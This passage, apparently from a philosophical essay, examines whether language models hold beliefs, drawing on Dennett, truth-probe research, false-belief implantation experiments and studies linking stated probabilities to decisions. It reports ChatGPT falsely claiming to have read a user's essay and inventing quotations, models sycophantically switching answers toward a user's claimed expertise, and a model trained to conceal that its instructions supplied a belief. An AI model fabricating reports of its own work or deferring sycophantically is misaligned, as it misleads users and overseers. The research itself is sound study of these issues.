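Late in his life, Dennett worried about the huge number of people adopting the intentional stance towards chatbots. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he compared programs that pass for human beings to counterfeit money. He wanted the law to punish people who make or distribute such "counterfeit people", and technology companies to mark their output so that others could recognise it. He wrote that people, even experts, find it almost impossible not to treat something as a person when it seems to talk sensibly with them.

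This is consistent with his theory of belief, because a strong temptation to take the intentional stance is not evidence that the stance works. In the essay he warned about deception and the loss of trust, and did not try to settle whether chatbots have beliefs. On his theory, a chatbot that fools people into thinking it is human may or may not be predictable enough to count as a believer.

An exchange from 2025 shows the difference. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. As Stone and Stojnić describe it, ChatGPT said it would read the essays as an editor would, and then praised one as "a stunning piece". Guinzburg became suspicious because it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram, which a reader of the essay would probably have noticed. ChatGPT insisted that it had read every word and quoted lines about both, but it had not retrieved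 the essay, and Guinzburg had written neither line.

Guinzburg had tested a belief attribution as Dennett recommended. If ChatGPT had known what was in her essay, it should have been able to discuss the details, and it couldn't. An interpretationist can therefore agree with Stone and Stojnić that ChatGPT's account of itself was false. The harm came from believing that account. A user who refused on principle to attribute any beliefs to chatbots would have avoided that harm too, but she would have had no quick way to predict the many things chatbots get right.

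Surveys suggest that many people think chatbots may be conscious, which goes much further than attributing beliefs to them. Shevlin cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a nonzero chance of having conscious experiences. In a later survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. These figures suggest that many users don't distinguish belief from consciousness.

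Shevlin thinks role play is a difficult attitude to recommend to the public. Theatre audiences can easily remember that they are watching actors, but companies design some companion chatbots to form relationships with users and to talk about their own emotions. To treat such a chatbot as a fictional character, a user has to keep suppressing reactions that its designers are trying to produce.

He suggested that designers should stop chatbots from claiming mental states they probably lack, such as emotions and bodily sensations, but that claiming beliefs may be acceptable. The footbridge chatbot could then tell the officer that it thinks the bridge is safe, but not that it would feel nervous walking across. Someone who thinks chatbots have no beliefs would want the chatbot to say only that the report lists no serious defects.

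## Looking for beliefs inside language models

A representationalist would look inside the network to find out whether the chatbot believed the footbridge was safe. Searle and Block argued that having thoughts depends on the right internal causes, but they had to argue from imagined machines. Researchers can now record every number a language model computes while it processes the inspection report, change some numbers, and run the model again.

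Researchers would first need to find a state in the model that represents the proposition that the bridge is safe. It should appear when the model reads about a sound bridge and not when it reads about a cracked one. The model would also have to use this state as a belief. If researchers removed it and changed nothing else, the chatbot should stop saying that a school group can cross, and an agent that was about to book a routine inspection should draft a closure notice instead.

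A small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello has internal states that come close to beliefs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might reconstruct the board from traces of the moves even if the model never did, so the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as good evidence that the model represents the board, though they note that some of its skill comes from many separate rules of thumb.

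The Othello model uses these states for only one task, but most people who look for beliefs in chatbots hope to find something more general. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask whether a model tags sentences as true or false and uses those tags to produce its text. Someone who could read the tags could check whether the chatbot still tagged "the bridge is safe" as true while it was playing the sceptic.

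### How a truth probe works

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers and revises the list at each of its layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per word at each. To train a truth probe, researchers give the model hundreds of sentences that they have labelled true or false. For each sentence they usually copy the list for the final word or full stop, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) does, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. The probe receives only these lists and the labels, and learns a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for true sentences and low for false ones. The researchers then test it on new sentences.

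Suppose the list had only two numbers. The first, *x*, measures how closely the model associates a city with a country. The second, *y*, is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. We train the probe only on sentences without "not", and it learns a weight of 1 for *x*. Since *y* is 0 in all of these sentences, the weight for *y* stays at 0. The score *z* then equals *x*, and the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns it into a probability.

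| Sentence | *x* | *y* | True? | Probe's probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 2 | 0 | Yes | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −2 | 0 | No | 0.12 |
| Paris is not in France. | 2 | 1 | No | 0.88 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | −2 | 1 | Yes | 0.12 |

This probe detects whether a city and a country go together, not whether a sentence is true. It would also classify sentences about Rome and Cairo perfectly, as long as none of them contained "not". Training it on all four sentences wouldn't help. Whatever weights *a* and *b* we give to *x* and *y*, the two true sentences score 2*a* and −2*a* + *b*, and the two false ones score −2*a* and 2*a* + *b*. Both pairs add up to *b*, so the true sentences can't both score higher than both false ones.

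If a probe this simple sorts all four sentences correctly, the model must have combined the two numbers itself and stored the result. A more complicated probe could combine them on its own, so we would learn less about the model from its success. *Not One Belief* (2026) also warns that a probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the model encodes.

Adding negations to a test is easier than ruling out every other property that goes along with truth. Researchers need to know the right labels, so they have to train probes on settled facts, which are also easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in the West. A probe that had learned to detect one of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests, but it could mislead us about the footbridge, on which there is no scientific consensus and nothing to look up.

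### The first probes and their failures

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without labels, looking for a reading that gave a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as a coherent believer's would. The next year, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false and reached high accuracy on their own test sentences.

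Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell had used sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but none such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. This happened even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Rephrasing sentences with negations also made the results of Burns and colleagues' method unreliable. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that too many properties besides belief pass that method's consistency test.

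Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true sentences above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But on sentences with "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, just as the toy probe would. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds of sentence. A probe's failure at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model has no mark of truth at another.

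### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on the early failures to propose four conditions that a state should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to some degree, and they think it is more helpful to call the state a belief the better it meets them. They admitted that on many theories a believer needs no such state, but they looked for one because chatbots' behaviour gave them so little evidence. For example, we can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a choice of bets, but a chatbot can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. This reason for looking inside is weaker now that some models work as agents and leave a long record of what they do.

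Accuracy requires a state to be mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer. Believers can be wrong, but a model's beliefs can explain its success only if many of them are true. The middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B meet this condition for simple sentences about cities, but don't clearly meet it for sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Poulis and colleagues found that probes could distinguish true sentences of this kind from false ones only at later layers, presumably because the model has to count first. Probes trained on simple facts also did much worse on sentences that take several steps to check.

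A coherent state assigns the same truth value to sentences that mean the same thing and opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation. If it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup." Layers 4 to 10 fail this test, since a probe there that classifies "Paris is in France" as true will also classify "Paris is not in France" as true. The middle layers do much better. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes carried over well to simple logical variations on a sentence, but less well to broad collections of quiz questions.

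The uniformity condition requires a state to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and judgements about right and wrong. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain sentences also worked in chat, scoring 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another on the same kind of sentence. But the paper cautions that such probes may track how coherent or likely a sentence is rather than whether the model believes it.

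In one sense, these results are too uniform. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." A reader of Tolkien agrees with this but doesn't believe that Mordor is a real place. If a model marks this statement in the same way as one about the boiling point of water, the mark may mean something like "This is the correct thing to say", and the model would need something else to distinguish fiction from fact.

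The same probes failed to detect when the model switched its answer to match the user's. Ying and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated them, adding that the user favoured a particular answer and had, for example, a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley. The model sometimes switched to the user's answer. The probes scored only about 0.55 at telling these cases from ones where it kept its original answer.

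Ying and colleagues count the switched answers as lies because they assume the model believed its first answer. But the model may have believed the expert, as a person might. *Not One Belief* cites an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted another model's internal marking of whether a proposition was true. If something similar happened here, there was no lie for the probes to detect. Probes trained on sycophantic answers did detect the switched answers, so something inside the model does differ when it gives them, but that could be because it is deferring to someone, not because it takes the answer to be false.

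The condition of use requires the model to rely on the state when producing text. If researchers pushed a chatbot's state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and it stopped recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, that would be good evidence of use. In a simpler version of this experiment, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether a sentence was true and found that altering the activity along the direction that seemed to mark truth could change its answer.

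When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their material together, including the sycophantic answers, it worked on everything, which suggests that the model contains a general mark of truth. But pushing the model's activity along that general direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one subject made it more confident in correct answers. So the state that best meets the condition of uniformity appears to fail as a candidate for belief, because the model may hardly use it. A model could still have beliefs if it marked truth differently for different subjects, but then a probe trained on statements about cities could not detect what it believes about a footbridge.

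### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can also give a model a new belief, or try to, and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false statements, one at a time. Some were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were technical errors that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest concerned recent events, either before or after the model's training data ended. They compared three methods:

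- They told the model the falsehood in its instructions. Another model wrote 20 versions designed to be as convincing as possible, and they used the one that worked best.
- They edited the network's weights directly, to replace one association with another.
- They trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the falsehood for granted. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

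One of the falsehoods was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would do more than repeat this when asked about baking temperatures. They had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which should be higher if the ovens run hotter. Models that had read the falsehoods in their instructions and models trained on the documents both applied them widely, though they often didn't apply the absurd ones in practical tasks. Editing the weights directly worked badly throughout.

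The first and third methods gave different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told each model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage that contained the falsehood, and had another model argue against it for four rounds. Models that had only been given the falsehood in their instructions often stopped asserting it. Those trained on documents usually kept asserting it, and sometimes argued that their opponent should accept it too. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

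Even training on documents instilled the absurd statements less firmly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say what this model believed about gravity, since a person who behaved this way might have learned the law for an examination without accepting it.

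Slocum and colleagues also applied an ordinary truth probe. It usually classified the falsehood as true and the fact replaced by the falsehood as false, both in models trained on documents and in models that had only read the falsehood in their instructions. We would have concluded from the probe alone that both kinds of model believed the falsehood. We know that the models given it in their instructions held it less firmly only because they backed down when challenged.

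Slocum and colleagues got a different result with a stricter probe. They taught a smaller model 20 falsehoods and 20 new truths, added 20 facts they hadn't taught it, and looked for any direction that separated true from false. They tested the probe on each of the 60 topics after training it on the other 59. It picked out most of the falsehoods. But when the model had learned them from documents, the probe missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warned that the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a falsehood the probe can pick out. Their invented documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

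The experiment shows that a fact learned from invented documents can work in a model much like a fact from its original training. This matters a great deal to anyone who already thinks language models believe ordinary facts. It is less useful for persuading someone who doubts that, because the experiment's standard of belief is how ordinary facts work in the model. If a model only acts in line with its training data about Paris, without believing it, then it may be doing the same with the invented documents about cakes.

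In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any statement placed between special markers in its instructions. In one test, the statement was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a user asked for help with an itinerary for the capital. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the statement without mentioning that its instructions had supplied it. On simple questions about statements not used in the training, the original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 other statements and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

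They then rewarded the model for never mentioning its instructions as the source. They acknowledged that this might stop the model mentioning them without changing what it believed. So they used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it points towards, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words came up often when the original model dealt with a false statement from its instructions, but in the trained models they came up about as rarely as when a model recalls something true.

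### Propositional interpretability and its critics

David Chalmers set out a more ambitious aim in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Much research on the insides of networks explains how they carry out particular tasks, but Chalmers wanted researchers also to describe what a system believes and wants, and how likely it thinks various things are. A central challenge he proposed was "thought logging", or building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes as they change. For the footbridge conversation, the log might record that the chatbot believed the plate was rusty, thought the bridge was probably safe, wanted to answer honestly, and later wanted to argue the other side. The officer could then check the log instead of relying on what the chatbot said.

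Truth probes are far from producing such a log, because researchers have to choose a sentence before they can test whether the model represents it as true. To produce a log, they would also have to identify which propositions the model was considering and distinguish beliefs from other attitudes, such as suppositions and desires, that can have the same content.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede (2026) argue that existing methods can't make these distinctions. They say researchers find a state, check it against a list of features that beliefs are supposed to have, and call it a belief if it has them, but other states can have the same features. Their main example is acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not you believe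 it. A walker who thinks the ice on a lake would probably hold may still accept that it won't, and walk around the lake.

Acceptances guide what we do, have to fit together to some extent, and can be about any subject, so they could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's list. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptances depend on what is at stake. If the walker's dog were drowning, she might run across the ice without having learned anything new about it. To find out whether someone believes a thing or only accepts it, we have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see what they do. Training a probe on a list of true and false sentences changes neither. Friedman and Duede add that some people may have different beliefs in different contexts, which probes would also have trouble detecting.

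Friedman and Duede draw a comparison with a dispute in neuroscience. Some fish find their way in the dark by producing an electric field. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to signals that affect the whole body. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that those signals mostly come from other fish, while prey disturb only a small part of the field. They then tried small disturbances in the laboratory and discovered a signal-filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with what language models do when the prompts, the tools and the length of the conversation vary. They think this could answer many practical questions about safety and trust without settling whether the models have beliefs.

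Their objection is convincing against anyone who relies on a probe alone. The ordinary probe in Slocum and colleagues' study couldn't distinguish a falsehood that a model would defend from one it would soon give up, though the model's behaviour revealed the difference. The Jacobian lens seems to have missed a similar difference. It showed no sign that Sutradhar and Roger's model took the statements in its instructions to be false, but the model gave them up more readily under pressure than models trained on documents about a single falsehood.

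But behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Sutradhar and Roger also gave their model statements about its own situation, to see whether this changed how it acted in tests of its conduct. They didn't claim that it believed the statements, because its behaviour alone couldn't show whether it believed them or was going along with what it had been told. Training can also remove behaviour that would show a model was only going along. If developers reward a model for never saying "according to my instructions", the absence of that phrase is no longer evidence that the model believes what it was told.

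The test that Friedman and Duede recommend would be more informative if we also examined the model's internal states. Suppose the officer gives the chatbot the same inspection report in two conversations. In one she asks for a caption for a postcard of the footbridge, and in the other she asks whether 200 runners can cross it at once. The chatbot calls the bridge safe in the first and advises against crossing in the second. It may have the same belief in both but require more certainty before it puts 200 people at risk. Or it may have no settled belief and accept whatever suits the task. Its answers fit either explanation. An internal state that tracked the evidence about the bridge would favour the first explanation if it stayed the same in both conversations, and the second if it changed with the stakes.

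For this to work, researchers would first have to check that the probe measures the same thing in both conversations, because Poulis and colleagues found that instructing a model to judge whether a sentence is correct changes the direction that marks truth. They could check by varying the evidence and watching what the chatbot does, as Friedman and Duede propose. Friedman and Duede don't object to combining such tests with probes. They say that internal methods are worth pursuing but are neither the whole story nor the largest part of it.

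An interpretationist such as Dennett would count a chatbot as a believer if it behaved like one under every combination of evidence and stakes, regardless of what a probe found. Researchers can test only a few of these combinations, so even an interpretationist can use internal evidence to help predict what the chatbot would do in the others.

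## Testing whether belief attributions predict language models

An interpretationist can test belief attributions without looking inside a network, by checking how well they predict what it does. Suppose a chatbot believes to some degree that a 70-year-old man has chronic kidney disease. That belief should affect the probability it gives when asked, whether it recommends a screening test, and which bets it would accept on whether he has the disease. Someone who knew a few of these responses should be able to predict the others. If the responses have little to do with one another, attributing a belief won't help predict them.

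The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder turned this idea into an experiment on nine language models and published it in September 2026 as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from a US national health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second domain was Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to find them and vote them out. The model read what one innocent player could have seen of a game between language models and judged whether a particular other player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, the model read about a survey experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

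For each case, Smolin and Wilder gave the model sixteen separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The model had to answer with a number, a point on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. The other thirteen prompts asked for a yes-or-no decision:

- One simply asked whether to screen the patient.
- Four said to screen him if the probability of disease was at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent.
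- Four offered a bet, such as winning 2 points if he had the disease and losing 1 point if he didn't.
- Four said how much worse it would be to miss a case than to screen a healthy person.

The bets and costs correspond to the thresholds. A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 breaks even when the probability of disease is one third, because the bettor then wins 2 points one third of the time and loses 1 point two thirds of the time. Someone who cared only about her average score would therefore accept this bet exactly when she would screen at a threshold of 33.3 per cent.

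Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had one latent belief, an unobserved number *z* between 0 and 1 that stands for how strongly the model acts as if the patient had the disease. They used about two thirds of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depends on *z*. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

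This would prove little if *z* could be related to the answers in any way. A single number can encode thirteen yes-or-no decisions as thirteen digits after the decimal point, but that number wouldn't be a belief about the patient. So Smolin and Wilder allowed only simple relationships. The model's stated probability had to equal *z* on average, and a higher *z* always had to make "yes" more likely.

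### From a belief to a decision

To predict decisions of a kind they hadn't used for fitting, they needed a formula that worked for any threshold:

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

Here Pr(act) is the probability that the model outputs "yes", and *τ* is the threshold, which is either stated in the model's instructions or implied by the bet or the costs. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.6 has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds.

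The formula is easier to use without logarithms. When *α* is 0, the odds that the model acts are the odds of *z* divided by the odds of *τ*, raised to the power *β*. Suppose that *β* is 2 and the model's latent belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.6. These values are invented:

| Instructed threshold | Odds of the threshold | 1.5 divided by those odds | Squared | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
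| 1/5 | 0.25 | 6 | 36 | 97% |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 90% |
| 3/5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3/4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20% |

With a threshold of one third, the odds of acting are 9 to 1, so the model recommends screening 90 per cent of the time. With a threshold of three quarters, the odds are 1 to 4, so it recommends screening 20 per cent of the time. It has the same belief about the patient in both cases, but its instructions require more certainty in the second.

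*β* measures how sharply the model distinguishes beliefs above the threshold from beliefs below it. If *β* were 0, the model would say yes half the time whatever it believed. If *β* were 10, it would almost always say yes at a threshold of one third and almost never at three quarters. *α* measures the model's general readiness to act. If *α* were −1.39, every number in the fourth column would be a quarter as large, and the chance of screening at a threshold of one third would fall from 90 to 69 per cent.

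The formula expresses Dennett's method mathematically. The belief is *z*, and *τ* takes the place of a desire because it reflects what the instructions make worth doing. But none of the instructed thresholds was above one third, so the results don't show whether the models would hold back when told to act only if they were nearly certain.

### Results for strong and weak models

For the most capable models, the predictions were good in all three domains. Smolin and Wilder measured them partly by concordance, which is the chance that the prediction correctly orders two patients to whom the model gave different answers. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. Predictions for the strong models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. They also had 60 to 90 per cent less squared error than always guessing the model's average answer. Predictions for the weaker models were much worse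 on both measures.

The strong models came close to a cut-off, answering yes when *z* was above a certain value and no when it was below. The weaker models were only slightly more likely to answer yes as *z* rose, with many exceptions. Adding a second latent number, or allowing more complicated relationships between *z* and the answers, made almost no difference to the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together.

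Smolin and Wilder then tried predicting unfamiliar kinds of decision. They fitted the formula to two of the three kinds of instruction (thresholds and costs, for example) and used it to predict decisions under the third (bets). They did the same with the three domains, then changed the instruction and the domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and still removed roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the squared error. The weaker models' decisions became considerably harder to predict. In these tests, only the formula came from other tasks; the observer still inferred *z* for each patient from some of the model's other answers about that patient.

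The weaker models also reacted differently to instructions that should have been equivalent. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on the matching threshold, which could be interpreted as risk aversion. Such a model may give an event a 60 per cent chance and turn down a bet that would be worth taking at 40 per cent. But if the extra margin is consistent, an observer can learn it and predict the refusal. Smolin and Wilder concluded that even the weaker models could usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though these don't correspond neatly to the probabilities the models state.

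Smolin and Wilder also tested how much these beliefs depend on what the model has just written. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about the case. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each passage and asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage the model had written. For example, a passage that dwelt on the patient's age might lead to answers around 30 per cent, and one that dwelt on his good health to answers around 10 per cent.

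They also gave all sixteen prompts to instances that had started from the same passage. One instance's answers helped predict another's even when the two had started from different passages, but the predictions were usually better when the passage was the same. So the latent belief belongs partly to the trained network and partly to the instance, which complicates the dispute about which of them is the believer.

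### Would a description without beliefs do as well?

We could predict the navigation app's detours as easily from the rule "It leaves out any road marked closed" as from a belief. To show that attributing beliefs to a language model predicts its behavior better than such rules do, we would need to compare it with the best description that leaves beliefs out. Smolin and Wilder compared their predictions with guessing the average answer and with more complicated versions of their own model, but they did not report a comparison with a predictor that ignored beliefs.

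One such predictor would learn directly from the patients' profiles. A statistician might find that a chatbot recommends screening for most people over 65 who have diabetes or high blood pressure. Her rule might predict its decisions about new patients as well as a latent belief does, or better. But the rule would be no use for questions about who is a werewolf, and she would have to start again for every new subject. Smolin and Wilder answer that their formula carries over to new domains and instructions, which an ordinary statistical predictor can't be expected to do. This resembles Bennett's condition that a belief attribution should unite episodes that would otherwise be unrelated.

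A description that keeps the number *z* but calls it a risk score is harder to rule out. A simple medical calculator that worked out a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would pass the kidney part of the test perfectly, and hardly anyone would say it had beliefs. But the calculator can't assess a player in Werewolf or a survey experiment. Someone who prefers to speak of scores has to say that the language model can produce a suitable score for almost any question and use it in whatever decision the user describes, which leaves them disagreeing with an interpretationist mostly about whether to use the word "belief".

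Another rival explanation is that the model follows the text it has produced. The sixteen prompts told the model to reason before answering, so it may often have written down a rough probability and compared it with the threshold. We could then predict its decision by reading that reasoning. The branching experiment fits this explanation. The explanation is compatible with the model having a belief, since people also work out what they think on paper, but it might mean that part of what fixes *z* is in the conversation rather than the network.

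Smolin and Wilder acknowledged that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Searle, for example, would say that they had measured only as-if intentionality. Even someone who shares Dennett's standard should be cautious about generalising the results, because every prompt asked for a single judgement or decision about one yes-or-no question. Users ask chatbots to do many other things, and Smolin and Wilder left longer tasks for future work.

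### Evidence that the beliefs are incoherent

Other researchers have found that language models often don't act in line with the confidence they express. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would earn at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured how likely each model thought the event was, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. If a model puts the chance at 80 per cent and the market's probability is 60 per cent, the model should bet that the event will happen.

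No model bet on the side that matched its own estimate more than 79 per cent of the time, and some, including the GPT models, bet against their estimates more often than with them. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because when the market gave a fair coin a 25 per cent chance of landing heads, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount.

The models might have revised their estimates after seeing the market's probability, since a market can be good evidence. But a forecaster who moved from 80 per cent towards the market's 60 would normally stop somewhere in between and still bet on the same side, though perhaps with less money. So deference to the market could explain smaller bets better than reversed ones.

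Pal and colleagues found weaker mismatches in two other tests. When given trivia questions and a search tool to use only when unsure, most models searched more often when their confidence was low, but not reliably. When a user told a model that its answer was wrong, the model sometimes gave up an answer it had been confident in and defended one it had doubted. GPT-4o was clearly more consistent than most of the others here, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than much smaller open models.

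The researchers offered two explanations and thought both were probably partly right. Their ways of measuring confidence may have missed the state that guides the models' actions, or the models may have no stable confidence to measure. Each model still mostly bet on the same side when the researchers changed how it should value money, which favours the first explanation because it shows that something was guiding the bets consistently. That something need not have been a belief about the event, since a model that always backed the market's favourite would be just as consistent.

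Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran a forerunner of Smolin and Wilder's experiment and found a closer match. They gave four models medical cases and asked for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. They reasoned that if the stated probability is the model's real belief, it should reflect all the information the model has that bears on the diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each of a group of patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. If those it diagnoses as ill have the disease more often than those it diagnoses as healthy, its decisions must have used information that its stated probability left out.

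This happened to some extent with every model in every medical task, but the effect was small for the better models. Using the diagnosis as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, and by 15 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. In a similar check, Smolin and Wilder found that the latent belief left out little of the information behind their most capable models' decisions.

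| Researchers | Models | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bets, searches and replies to challenges with measured confidence | Frequent mismatches, even in some strong models |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | Diagnoses with stated probabilities | Mismatches in every task, small for the best models |
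| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 3 4B | Each group of answers with the belief inferred from the others | Good predictions for strong models, poor for weak ones |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Pal and colleagues took a model's measured confidence at face value and tested whether its bet was rational. Smolin and Wilder let an observer learn how each kind of answer related to the latent belief, so a model could be predictable in their test without being rational. A model that always demanded far better odds than it should would do badly on the first test and well on the second. The two groups also tested no models in common, and Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are newer.

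Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rises with general capability, but in Pal and colleagues' tests a model's skill at a task was only moderately related to its consistency. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but failed to act on it, even when mistakes carried severe penalties. This is hard to reconcile with the strong models' good use of instructions about costs, unless those models were newer or their decisions were easier. Running GPT-5.6 Terra on Pal and colleagues' betting questions would help resolve these conflicts.

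### Probabilities that don't add up

A model's probabilities can also contradict one another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40 per cent chance of being a smoker, and a chance of heart disease of 30 per cent if the patient smokes and 10 per cent if not. The overall chance of heart disease must then be 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10, or 18 per cent. If the model gives 25 per cent instead, its probabilities are incoherent, but it may still make every decision about the patient as someone who believed 25 per cent would.

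Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on their tests of decisions did not necessarily give probabilities that added up. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models' answers often broke the rules of probability when they came from separate conversations, though stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder's method treats each answer as a noisy sign of the model's belief and doesn't require separate answers to agree exactly, which could help to reconcile their findings with these.

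Another test is whether a model revises its probabilities consistently when given new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of having a disease, and estimates that a positive blood test is four times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. The initial odds of disease are 1 to 4. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result multiplies them by four, making them 1 to 1, or a 50 per cent chance. If the model gives 35 per cent instead, its estimates are inconsistent.

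Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured such departures from Bayes' theorem for several methods of getting language models to update on evidence. Some methods gave nearly the result the theorem requires, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. But the rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the models' probabilities give an inaccurate picture of the world. In the example, if the test is actually about twice as informative as the model said, then 35 per cent is close to the truth, and applying Bayes' theorem to the model's wrong figure would have given a worse answer.

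More capable models seem to follow Bayes' theorem more closely, according to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, which compared models not yet trained as assistants. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that even models trained to reason at length overreacted to new data. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama 3.1 70B estimate its opponent's cards in poker. The model made too little use of how the opponent had played and badly misjudged how common weak hands are.

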